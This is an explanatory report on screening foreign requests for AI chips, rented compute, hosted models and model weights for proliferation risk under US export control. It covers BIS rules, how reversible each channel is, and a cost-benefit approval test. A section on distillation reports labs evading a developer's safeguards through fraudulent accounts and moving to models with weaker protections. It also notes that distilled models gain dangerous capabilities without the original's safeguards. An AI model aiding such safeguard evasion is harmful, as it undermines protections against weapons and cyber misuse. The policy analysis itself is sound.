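# Screening foreign requests for AI models and compute for proliferation risk before approval

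## What pre-approval screening covers and who does it

Pre-approval screening is the review of a foreign request for advanced AI technology before the technology is provided. A company or research group abroad may ask to buy AI chips, rent time on them, use a powerful model or get a copy of one. A licensing officer in the supplier's government, the supplier's own compliance staff, or both in turn may decide whether the deal can go ahead and on what terms. They judge proliferation risk, which is the chance that the transfer gives a dangerous capability (weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations, military intelligence) to an actor that should not have it.

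Pre-approval screening grew out of export control, the laws under which states license sales of arms and of "dual-use" goods, meaning civilian goods with military uses. Most of what exists for AI is American and dates from 2025 and 2026. The central agency is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses dual-use exports under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

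### Five things a foreign developer can ask for

Suppose a drug-discovery company in São Paulo wants advanced AI for its research. The company has roughly five ways to get it, and each would leave it in possession of something very different.

The most tangible option is to buy chips. The company orders a few racks of servers with advanced processors and installs them in its own building. The chips it uses to screen molecules can also train a language model, and the company can resell them, move them, or let someone else log in.

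The company can also rent compute, paying for time on servers that stay in another firm's data centre. The law firm WilmerHale stresses in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that such a customer typically receives no hardware, software or technology, only the use of the chips' computing power. When the rental ends, the company keeps whatever it made, including any trained model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). US policy changed in response to a more worrying case than a drug company's. In the mid-2020s Chinese firms could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but could, it seemed, rent time on them elsewhere. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links this to the rise of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand among the top importers of AI chips.

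A third route is hosted access. The company opens an account and uses an app or a programming interface to send questions to a model that stays on the developer's servers and get answers back. The developer can log the questions, refuse some of them, and close the account. But Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) points out that the outputs of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, can in some cases themselves count as export-controlled technology.

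If the standard model isn't good enough at chemistry, the company might pay the developer to fine-tune it by training it further on the company's own laboratory results. Depending on the contract, the developer may keep the tuned model, which makes this a more specialised kind of hosted access, or hand over the file. Either way, the company's staff will probably pick up some know-how from the engineers they work with, and nobody can revoke that.

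Last, the company can ask for the model weights themselves. Whoever has this file can copy it, run it on any adequate hardware without the developer seeing, and retrain the model, including to stop it from refusing dangerous requests.

Export control fits these five requests unevenly because lawmakers designed it for things that cross borders. Chips and weights do, but rented compute and hosted access send little across a border except instructions and results. In guidance that WilmerHale quotes, BIS advised that supplying computational capacity as a service fell outside the EAR, since the provider ships or transmits no commodity, software or technology to the user. BIS has since moved away from that position, with a June 2026 letter that briefly put two of Anthropic's hosted models under a licence requirement and a November 2026 remote access rule on data centres that serve companies from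 arms-embargoed countries. WilmerHale doubts that existing law clearly supports every part of the November rule.

### Two senses of proliferation

People who worry about AI and proliferation have two different concerns, and a request can raise one without raising the other.

In the first sense, a model helps someone build a weapon or mount a cyberattack. The weapon spreads, and the AI is an input, like a machine tool or a precursor chemical. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, gives the example of a foreign company that plans to pass an American model to another entity overseas, where it might contribute to developing a missile. Existing law already covers this case well. According to CSET, the EAR have for more than thirty years barred anyone from exporting a US-origin item, however ordinary, without a license if they know it will support a missile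 or a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon.

In the second sense, proliferation happens a step earlier, when the ability to build such models spreads. A government with enough chips and competent engineers can train its own model without safeguards, then train a better one the next year. This is the main concern in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the November rule. BIS wants to keep companies from countries of concern from training advanced models on chips that depend on US technology. It justifies this by what the resulting models could enable, including better weapons of mass destruction, better conventional weapons, coordinated cyber-espionage and disinformation.

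For the first kind of risk, a reviewer needs to know what the customer is making and for whom. For the second, quantity and ownership matter more. The São Paulo company would learn very little about how to build a frontier model from its chat account. But an order for many thousands of chips could matter a great deal, even if nobody at the company has ever thought about weapons, because of who might end up using the chips. Export officials use the term "diversion" when an approved item or service passes to an unapproved user or use.

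The November rule from BIS refers to "advanced SI semiconductors" and "SI models", where SI stands for Super Intelligence. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, which makes "SI" the executive branch's replacement for "AI". According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the new term covers the same technologies as the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence, and agencies need not revise older documents. An SI chip is therefore an AI chip, and the term does not imply that anyone has built a machine smarter than people. The text of the order, which the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reprints, limits the instruction to non-statutory documents. BIS can therefore regulate "SI chips" and rescind the "AI Diffusion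 Rule" on the same page.

### How export control works

Under BIS's *General Prohibitions*, a person may carry out a transaction without a licence unless the regulations require one. BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* lists five questions that help the exporter determine whether they do: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and what else the recipient does.

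Screening starts with the Commerce Control List, which gives each sensitive item an entry number and the reasons for controlling it. Advanced AI chips come under entry 3A090 and the computers that contain them under 4A090. Exporters normally classify their own items without BIS's help and are responsible for mistakes. Anything subject to the EAR but not on the list is classed as EAR99 and often needs no licence. BIS created a separate entry for model weights, 4E091, in January 2025 and removed it in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Technology and software that are already public mostly fall outside the EAR.

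The next check is the destination. For each reason for control, a Country Chart marks with an X the destinations that require a licence. Countries are also grouped, and the group that comes up most in AI cases is Country Group D:5, the states under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Countries that aren't adversaries can also face a licence requirement. BIS added Brazil and four South-East Asian states in November 2026 because it saw a higher-than-normal risk of diversion there. A seller shipping advanced chips to the company in São Paulo would now need a licence, unless the company had an American parent and the seller filed the required reports. After delivery, a licence may also be required to send the chips on to a third country (a "reexport") or pass them to a new user in the same country (a "transfer (in-country)"). Some items made abroad with US technology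 are also subject to the EAR.

End-use and end-user controls also apply to unlisted items. Even ordinary software needs a licence if the exporter knows that it is going to a weapons programme, or if the recipient is on the Entity List, BIS's register of restricted organisations. CSET calls the end-use rules "catch-all" controls and explains that "knowledge" includes awareness that a prohibited use is highly probable. An exporter who deliberately avoids finding out also counts as knowing. If a deal has odd features, which compliance officers call red flags, the exporter must resolve its suspicions before shipping.

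A related rule applies to fine-tuning. Without a licence, a US person (which includes US companies) may not perform any contract or service that it knows will support nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons work in the places the regulations specify, or will support certain military-intelligence users. This applies even to items outside the EAR. An American engineer who tunes a freely downloadable model for a bioweapons project is therefore breaking the law by helping, whether or not the EAR covers the model. The rule's weakness is that it applies only if the engineer knows what the work will support or BIS has warned them.

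That warning is the "is-informed" letter, which BIS can use to notify a company that particular transactions now need a licence, even though nothing on the list would require one. CSET notes that BIS can give this notice orally or in writing, and that the company may not supply the items once it has been notified. BIS can issue a letter much faster than a new regulation and can direct it at a single firm. This makes controls less predictable, since other firms have to guess from one company's letter whether they will receive one too.

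Exports can also happen without anything leaving the country. Under BIS's *Export* (2016), releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. BIS's *Release* covers letting someone inspect an item that reveals the technology, discussing the technology with them, and using "access information", such as a password or decryption key, to cause a release. If the São Paulo company sends two engineers to California to sit with the developer's team, their conversations could require a licence when the technology is controlled for Brazil. According to Just Security, each person needs a separate application with a résumé, which officials assess for the risk of diversion, and cannot access the controlled work until there is a decision.

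Some transactions need no individual licence because they qualify for a licence exception, a standing permission for deals that meet stated terms. Exceptions mostly waive requirements that come from the list and the Country Chart. They generally don't override end-use controls, embargoes or orders that bar a named person from exporting. The short-lived AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that was never enforced, included an exception for small orders. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes it as covering up to 26.9 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the BIS measure of computing power, per recipient per year.

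If no exception applies, the exporter files an application, and the outcome depends heavily on the review standard. Under a presumption of denial, officials reject the application unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. Under case-by-case review, they weigh the particular buyer, item and use, with no presumption either way. Wiley Rein's *BIS New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) reports that under the 2025 control on model weights, most destinations faced a presumption of denial, while eighteen foreign partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, had a presumption of approval. BIS chose case-by-case review for the data centres covered by its November 2026 rule.

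### Bans, safety tests and penalties

Screening assesses each request individually, whereas a flat ban refuses a whole class of buyers or goods. Export control also includes measures close to bans, such as denial orders, which strip a person of export privileges and which BIS overrides only in exceptional cases. Case-by-case screening takes more work, and officials can wrongly approve or wrongly deny a request, but it lets them treat a real pharmaceutical company differently from a shell company that places the same order.

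Safety testing before public release examines the model without considering particular customers, so a model could do well in every test and still be unsuitable for a particular buyer. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, concerns this kind of testing. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the order encourages developers to give the US government and certain critical infrastructure operators access to advanced models 30 days before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts. The order also disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance of the development or release of models, according to Eastern Mirror's *Donald Trump signs AI order to boost cyber defence*. Export licensing has a separate legal basis.

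Punishment is a poor substitute for screening when the item transferred is a file, because a fine imposed after the violation does not retrieve the copies. But conditions on an approval would mean little without penalties for breaking them. Breaking the terms of a licence violates the EAR, as does dealing in an item that one knows was exported illegally.

### Who screens today

Governments screen requests by requiring licences. In the United States, BIS handles applications for dual-use goods, while the State Department controls arms and "defense services", a category that can include using AI to help a foreigner design a weapon. Other agencies also shape BIS policy. In its announcement of the November rule, BIS (2026) attributes the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, and WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement between agencies. Companies screen too,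 through know-your-customer checks on who the buyer is, who owns it and what it intends to do. The November rule requires chip sellers to obtain and keep records of a foreign data centre's checks on its own customers (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Licensing officers usually see only the requests that a company has recognised as needing a licence, so a careless or dishonest seller can keep a bad request from reaching the government. No international body reviews requests for AI models or compute. The older multilateral export-control regimes help governments coordinate, but each member decides on its own licences.

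## How spread through model weights differs from spread through data centres

Sooner or later a licensing officer will approve the wrong applicant, and how much of the damage can be undone depends on what the applicant received. Suppose the São Paulo drug company turns out to be a front for another state's weapons programme. If it was renting chips, the provider can cut it off the same afternoon. If it bought chips, investigators at least know there are several tonnes of equipment to look for. If it received the model weights, the developer can ask for them back, but the company can return them and still keep a copy.

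### Copying and moving

A model's size on disk is its number of parameters, or individual weights, times the bytes each one takes up. One trillion parameters at one byte each make a file of 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A line that carries 10 gigabits a second, a common speed in a data centre, moves that file in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes (arithmetic). According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese developer Z.ai, also called Zhipu, designed its delayed flagship GLM-5.5 with roughly 3 trillion parameters. At the same precision and line speed, moving it would still take only 40 minutes (arithmetic). Each further copy needs only storage, and a pocket-sized drive can hold one.

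Anyone who has a model's weights can copy the file as often as they need, but every chip has to be manufactured, and the thousandth costs about as much as the first. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* describes leaked remarks from July 2026 in which Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese developer DeepSeek, told investors that he needed 200,000 Huawei 950 chips to train a frontier model. Huawei could supply 16,000.

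The file still needs hardware to run on. An H100, a common Nvidia AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a 1-terabyte model needs at least 13 of them to fit, which in practice means two standard eight-chip servers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that misuse of the largest downloadable models comes mostly from well-resourced actors, since serving and fine-tuning such models takes substantial compute and expertise. That seems right for lone criminals, but it is less reassuring about states and mid-sized companies, for which two servers are a small purchase. Storing each parameter in half a byte also lets the same model fit on one server, usually with some loss of quality.

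### What an outsider can see

Satellites can spot large data centres, but a cluster can be big enough to concern regulators and still be too small to notice from above. BIS's 12,000,000 TPP threshold falls at about 760 H100-class chips. Each chip draws about 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so the cluster draws roughly 1 megawatt. A large office building can use as much power, and the cluster would fit on one of its floors.

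Liang's 200,000 chips would need about 260 megawatts if each drew as much as an H100 (arithmetic). A site that size has its own substation and long rows of cooling equipment, takes many months to build, and is certainly known to the local utility. Only large facilities are this easy to detect. Someone who spreads 7,600 chips over ten ordinary buildings will train more slowly, because the sites have to keep exchanging data, but no analyst will be able to identify the buildings from an image. The sixteen chips that run a finished 1-terabyte model draw about 21 kilowatts (arithmetic), roughly as much as three home car chargers.

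Inspectors have to enter a data centre, however visible it is, to find out what its owner is doing there. Once inside, they can count the chips, compare serial numbers with the export papers and ask for records of who ran what. They can check much less when the item is a file of model weights, because the holder can open its servers, delete the weights while the inspector watches, and still keep a copy somewhere else.

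### Cutting off supply and taking things back

A data centre needs steady supplies of power and spare parts, and newer chips if its owner wants to keep up. Chinese developers who rent computing abroad also depend on the data centre operators, and the November remote access rule will test how much that dependence matters. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some operators who already serve companies from restricted jurisdictions must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to people who spoke to Reuters for the story in The Business Times. These forecasts are anonymous, and a company facing a new control has some reason to exaggerate the harm. Even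 if they are accurate, Moonshot would release new models more slowly but keep every model it has already trained.

Chips that a foreign company owns are harder to withdraw than chips it rents. The seller can refuse repairs, and a government can block future shipments, but the chips already installed will keep working for years unless whoever controls the building removes them.

Hosted access and rented compute fall between handing over a file and equipping a data centre, and the provider can end both. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what the host of a model can do: monitor usage, limit its rate, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and withdraw the model. The developer can do none of these things with a downloaded copy. The new holder can retrain it, build it into an autonomous agent and pass the result on. The *International AI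 Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a host can roll out a fix to all its users, while the developer of a downloadable model can't make anybody install one.

The US government revoked foreign access to hosted models with its June 2026 letter to Anthropic. According to the National Law Review, foreign users lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within days of release, and Fable returned on 1 July with extra safeguards. In the same month Z.ai published GLM-5.2 with open weights, which the US government could not have recalled. But President Macron complained at the G7 summit about a country that could "turn off the switch" overnight, and a customer who shares his worry will value hosted access less or download a Chinese model.

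Ending renters' access to compute doesn't take away the models they have already trained, either. BIS evidently had this in mind in January 2026, when it moved exports of H200-class chips to China to case-by-case review. The National Law Review describes nine certifications, one of which commits cloud companies that receive the chips not to transfer model weights trained on them.

People who use a hosted model keep the answers it gives them. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes tests by the Law Reform Institute on publicly available models from four leading US developers. When asked plain questions, without tricks, every model produced information that would probably count as controlled technical data for at least one category of defence article. The testers didn't build anything to check that the information was correct, so the tests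 are evidence that models leak controlled information, but not that the information would produce a working weapon.

| | Model weights | Hosted access | Rented compute | A data centre of one's own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of another copy | Storage only | A fee for each use | Rent for each hour | Full price of more chips |
| Time to move | Minutes | No file to move | Results move in minutes; chips stay put | Weeks or months |
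| Visibility | Almost none | Provider can log exchanges | Provider knows the customer and the load | High for large sites only |
| Continuing supply | Only hardware to run it | Complete dependence | Complete dependence | Power, spares, newer chips |
| Taking it back | Impossible in practice | Immediate, but the user keeps the answers | Immediate, but the customer keeps trained models | Slow, and needs local authority |
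| Inspection afterwards | Cannot rule out hidden copies | Provider's logs | Provider's records | Inspectors can count chips |
| What the holder can change | Everything in the model | Prompts, plus any tuning on offer | The software and models that run | Software, models and hardware |

### An approval test that counts revocation

A reviewer can put these differences into a simple rule. Let B be the benefit of approving the request, p the chance that the recipient or someone downstream misuses what it gets, and L the loss if that happens. Let r be the share of the loss that revocation can still prevent. Misuse then costs L minus the preventable part rL, and it happens with probability p, so approval is worthwhile when

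B > p × L × (1 − r).

The highest tolerable chance of misuse is B / (L × (1 − r)). Suppose B is 10 and L is 1,000, in the same unit. If revocation can prevent 80% of the loss, as might be true of a well-monitored hosted service, the reviewer can tolerate a 5% chance of misuse. Revocation prevents none of the loss from released weights, so r is 0 and the limit falls to 1%. An applicant with a 3% chance of misuse should therefore get hosted access rather than the weights.

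An off switch helps only if somebody notices the misuse in time to use it. One can think of r as the chance of noticing multiplied by the share of the harm still to come at that point. If a provider catches only half of all misuse, r cannot exceed 0.5, and the tolerable p falls to 2% (arithmetic). The value of r also depends on the customer's aim. Closing an account interrupts a hacking campaign that relies on the model every day, but it does little about a user who wanted one design and already has it.

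The biggest of the test's many omissions is probably whether the applicant could get something just as good elsewhere. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this for the public release of weights. In the model, each group of actors finds an adequate substitute at a random time, with a constant rate of λ per year, through theft, a foreign release, distillation or its own work. After t years of restriction, the chance that a group still has no substitute is e^(−λt), and release adds only that fraction of the full capability uplift. In Commey's baseline, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for ordinary defenders. Release after one year would therefore add 39% of the full uplift for the adversaries and 50% for the defenders (calculated from those rates).

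The same reasoning roughly applies to a single applicant. If refusal merely delays a capable adversary, L should shrink to about 390, which raises the tolerable p for weights from 1% to 2.6%. But an honest applicant can find substitutes too, so B shrinks to about 5, which brings the calculated limit back down to 1.3%. The two corrections nearly cancel at these rates but wouldn't at others, and Commey assumed the rates rather than measuring them. Each of the paper's four release policies comes out best for some inputs in the range. Opportunists with no other route to the capability get almost the full uplift from a release, which is a reason not to approve one just because a foreign intelligence service could have managed without it. Commey also uses separate terms for irreversible loss and ordinary misuse, because nobody can recall copied parameters.

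The estimate also leaves out time. A hosting contract runs for a year or two, but a recipient can keep a file of model weights for as long as they want. A 1% chance of a leak each year adds up to nearly 10% over ten years. Models go out of date, so the loss from a leak in the ninth year may be small, but a reviewer who gives a single number for p still has to decide which years it covers. The risk also grows with the number of approvals. Fifty independent transfers, each with a 1% chance of a leak, give a 39% chance of at least one. With weights, one leak may be enough to make the model widely available, because the copy can end up on a public server.

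Nobody can reliably tell an applicant who poses a 1% risk from one who poses a 5% risk, so the rule is more useful for comparing channels than for judging applicants. For the same B and L, the reviewer can accept five times as much risk when r is 0.8 as when r is 0, however uncertain the applicant's own risk is.

### Theft, publication and distillation

So far, AI capability has spread because someone requested it and an official or a company agreed. It can also spread without a request, and a system that screens requests cannot prevent that.

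Theft is the most obvious way for weights to spread. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) catalogues 38 ways to attack a developer's weights and proposes five levels of security, the highest meant to withstand the most capable states. Thieves leave the original in place, so a developer may never find out, and a lack of reported thefts would be weak evidence that none had occurred. Some early leaks began with people who had permission to use the weights. Meta screened researchers case by case before giving them its first LLaMA model in February 2023, and within about two weeks the weights were circulating on file-sharing networks. Screening an organisation also doesn't screen everyone who works there. In January 2024 Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, said that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a Mistral model.

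Open publication is simpler, since the developer just posts the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best open models less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks. The gap may be smaller on some dangerous skills. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested its open-weight gpt-oss-120b before release in August 2025 and found it only 1.2 percentage points worse than its frontier closed model on hands-on biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Other developers then build on published models. The National Law Review says that Alibaba's Qwen family has passed one billion downloads and underlies roughly 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. K2 Think, from the United Arab Emirates, and Singapore's flagship SEA-LION both build on Qwen, and no US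 licensing officer had a say in Qwen's release or reuse.

Distillation is the route with the most new evidence. A developer collects a strong "teacher" model's answers to questions and trains a "student" model on them. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. The proliferation concern is that a developer could distil a competitor's model through ordinary hosted access, because the student's weights belong to whoever trained it.

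A small amount of data is enough to get some benefit. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to further train a Qwen model, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents.

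Recent campaigns are much larger. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. By September, Anthropic had counted seven labs running such campaigns since the February disclosure (*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, 2026). It attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July, more than nine times the February total for all three labs. It attributed over 23 million to Moonshot in the same months, and over 12 million to DeepSeek in two weeks of July. Some of the increase may come from better detection, and the periods differ from lab to lab, so these figures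 don't give a reliable growth rate.

All of this is Anthropic's own account, and Anthropic competes with these labs and campaigns for tighter export controls. Reuters' reporting on Z.ai offers some support. One source blamed the delay to GLM-5.5 partly on better safeguards against distillation, as The Business Times reports, which suggests that the answers obtained through distillation matter. How much they matter is still disputed. A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms and data, and Moonshot attributes the gains in its Kimi K3 to changes in the model's architecture.

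A distilled model can pick up some skills of the model it learns from, but not all of them, and training it still requires chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation hurts Chinese labs sooner, because it affects the later refinement of existing models, while limits on remote compute hurt the initial training runs for new flagship models. Kimi K3 may have needed both distillation and foreign chips, if White House science adviser Michael Kratsios is right that Moonshot trained it on Nvidia chips that it had smuggled in or used remotely in Thailand.

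A model distilled from another model learns its skills but not its safeguards. Anthropic says its own research found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the exchanges harvested from the original model contain little about either subject. If so, filtering out dangerous questions would not be enough to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, since the distilled model also learns general reasoning.

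Hosts have defences, but protecting one model can push the problem onto others. Zhipu gave up on Fable after stronger cyber safeguards spoiled its attempts, and moved to Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's model because its staff thought those had weaker protections. SenseTime, another of the seven labs, bought some of its transcripts from data vendors, who got them from intermediaries that logged their users' conversations, so closing SenseTime's accounts would not have stopped it from getting those transcripts.

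In the approval test, the value of r for hosted access therefore depends on how the customer uses the model. If the customer wants help with day-to-day work, revoking access stops most of the help still to come. But if the customer is collecting answers to train a model on, the host can't delete what the customer has already collected, so each day before detection moves r closer to zero, its value for weights.

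### The nuclear comparison

Nuclear weapons are the usual precedent for controlling a dangerous technology through its inputs, but the precedent fits data centres much better than model weights.

A state that wants a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes large, specialised plants. Knowledge has been less of an obstacle. In the Nth Country Experiment, run by California's Livermore laboratory in the 1960s, a few young physicists with no weapons background worked out a credible bomb design from public literature in about three years. Inspectors therefore concentrate on the material and the plants. Chips and power similarly limit who can train a frontier model. Few firms can make the chips, the biggest sites are hard to hide, and the United States and China control roughly 90% of the computing power used for frontier development, according to the National Law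 Review. Liang's complaint to his investors fits this comparison, since he was short of chips rather than expertise.

Even chips are harder to monitor than nuclear material. Almost nobody has an innocent reason to own highly enriched uranium, whereas banks, hospitals and film studios all buy AI chips, and Transformer puts Huawei's expected output for 2026 at 750,000. A few hundred missing chips probably have an ordinary commercial explanation. Nuclear inspectors also have a fairly stable threshold. The International Atomic Energy Agency counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as the approximate amount from which someone could make a bomb, and physics limits how much that number can change. There is no similar limit on how far the compute needed for a dangerous model can fall. Z.ai claims that its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, matches models of two to three trillion.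 The company is describing its own product, but if the claim is even half true, any threshold set in chips will need regular revision.

Model weights seem more like a bomb design, but they are easier to put to use. A bomb design is useless without nuclear material. The network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold Libya a weapon design as well as centrifuge equipment, but when Libya gave up its programme in 2003, it was still far short of the enriched uranium needed to build the weapon. A buyer of stolen weights needs only a server or two to run the model, which can then do the work that the designers would have done. It can answer questions, write code and correct its own mistakes for as long as the servers have power.

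A buyer whose model explains how to grow a pathogen still needs a laboratory and people who can use one. Compute also limits how much anyone can do with a stolen model. Sixteen chips serve a small group, but a state that wanted thousands of copies searching for software flaws around the clock would need a data centre. Controls on chips can therefore limit the damage even after the weights have spread. They help least when the harm doesn't depend on scale. A team that wants advice on a single weapon, for example, needs only one running copy.

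## Which chip and compute requests need a licence

Officials can refuse a request only if the law requires a licence for it, and most requests don't need one. The US government has tried two ways of deciding which ones do. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence for exports of advanced chips worldwide, then exempted the buyers that worried BIS least. The remote access rule of November 2026 requires a licence when chips will serve companies from arms-embargoed countries, and for most shipments to five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. It doesn't affect most buyers.

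### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS published the first of these rules, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, five days before President Biden left office. According to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), the rule put a worldwide licence requirement on chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and on some slower chips. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, more than three times the cut-off.

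The rule let some orders go ahead without an individual licence, because BIS could hardly have reviewed every order in the world. The exception for small orders covered roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs per buyer a year, according to a White House description cited by the National Law Review (2026). Companies from the closest partner countries had their own exception, and large operators from those countries could also apply for what Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* calls a universal authorisation, a single approval to build data centres around the world. BIS limited the total computing power that countries in the middle tier, neither close partners nor under embargo, could receive. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) sums up the criteria as the sensitivity of the destination, the quantity,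 and the security terms that the recipient accepted.

Unlike case-by-case review, a national cap still works when an applicant fools the reviewer, because limiting a country's total imports makes it matter less which of its companies are fronts. But a cap also restricts every honest buyer in the country, and governments that considered themselves American partners found that Washington had ranked them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes protests from industry and from US partners and allies. In May 2025, under President Trump, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule that set the caps, saying that it burdened American companies and would have hurt relations with dozens of countries by relegating them to a second tier.

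BIS took eighteen months to produce the replacement it had promised. Morrison Foerster notes that in the meantime companies couldn't be sure which parts of the old rule still applied, because some parts had only restated existing BIS guidance.

### Licensing by who uses the chips

The remote access rule covers rented computing, which an older control didn't expressly mention. Since 17 November 2023, that control has required sellers to get a licence to supply advanced chips to a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, even if the office receiving them is elsewhere. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated this requirement in May. BIS calls the remote access rule a "logical extension" of the older control.

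The new control is § 744.24 of the EAR, in force since 19 November 2026. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers that contain them, to a foreign data centre if the exporter knows that the data centre provides or will provide more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. This includes companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. Licence exceptions don't apply unless BIS says otherwise. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists Cambodia, Iraq, Lebanon and Haiti among the D:5 countries, although the firm considers China the main target.

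The licence requirement is almost the same whichever foreign country the data centre is in. The National Law Review points out that chips installed in the United States have never been exported, so the text doesn't cover a Chinese company that rents them there. American ownership doesn't exempt a foreign site, so a US cloud company with a data centre in Norway needs a licence on the same terms as a Norwegian company.

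BIS counts the computing capacity that covered companies receive, not the size of the site. For example, an operator with 50,000 H100s that rents 500 of them to Chinese customers stays under the threshold, while an operator with 800 that rents them all to such customers exceeds it. Splitting the chips between buildings doesn't keep an operator under the threshold if the buildings are "linked data centres", meaning sites that share resources and workloads as one pool. A digital link is enough. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing they sell to covered companies from the rest. A customer that rents 700 chips from each of five unconnected operators seems to stay under the threshold at each one. If the customer then joined the five sites into one pool, they might well count as linked, but the operators might not notice.

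The control also covers computing that somebody else uses on a covered company's behalf. Holland & Knight quote BIS's explanation, which includes a customer from an unrestricted country that trains or helps to train models for a D:5 company, or provides models to one. The last case is very broad. For example, a Singaporean start-up might rent 1,000 H100s, train a model on them and supply it to a bank in Shanghai. The company renting out the chips may now need a licence, even though the start-up has no Chinese owner and no Chinese chips.

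Chips already in place can need a licence later if their use changes. Suppose a data centre in Oslo buys 5,000 chips to serve a local bank, the bank leaves, and the operator signs up a Chinese AI developer to use 1,000 of them. Although no chips cross a border, BIS treats the change from a permitted use to a restricted one as a "transfer (in-country)". The operator must therefore get a licence first, even if it bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export. Sellers who ship without a licence must tell the recipient that such a change would need one.

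### What the seller has to find out

Companies that sell chips and servers are responsible for much of the screening. A note to § 744.24 adds to the usual "knowledge" standard by setting out what an exporter should have asked. BIS expects the exporter to obtain information about the checks the data centre runs on its customers, and to be able to hand that information over.

A server maker in Texas that gets an order for 2,000 chips from a Norwegian operator has to find out who will rent them and whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau owns or controls those renters, directly or through other companies. If a renter is a cloud company, the server maker may also have to ask about that company's customers, since indirect access counts.

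The operator may refuse to answer, perhaps because its contracts promise confidentiality, or may not know. BIS treats either as a red flag and presumes that the exporter knows of a restricted use, although it would ordinarily need evidence that the exporter knew or avoided knowing. The exporter then has to resolve the doubt, apply for a licence or give up the sale.

The ownership check is wider than the licence requirement it supports. The requirement depends on headquarters, but a company in Singapore can have a controlling shareholder in Beijing and no Chinese parent company. According to the National Law Review, BIS wants to stop companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". Holland & Knight reads the note as extending "ultimate parent" to include control as well as ownership. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To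 Significant Computing Power* (2026) goes further and describes the requirement as covering any entity that D:5 companies or individuals own or control. Exporters will probably follow the broadest reading, because guessing wrong would be a violation.

All of this still depends on what renters tell the operator. A front company whose ownership papers raised no concerns would pass both sets of checks, and the seller would bear little blame because it had kept good records.

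### The recommender exception and the 90-day deadline

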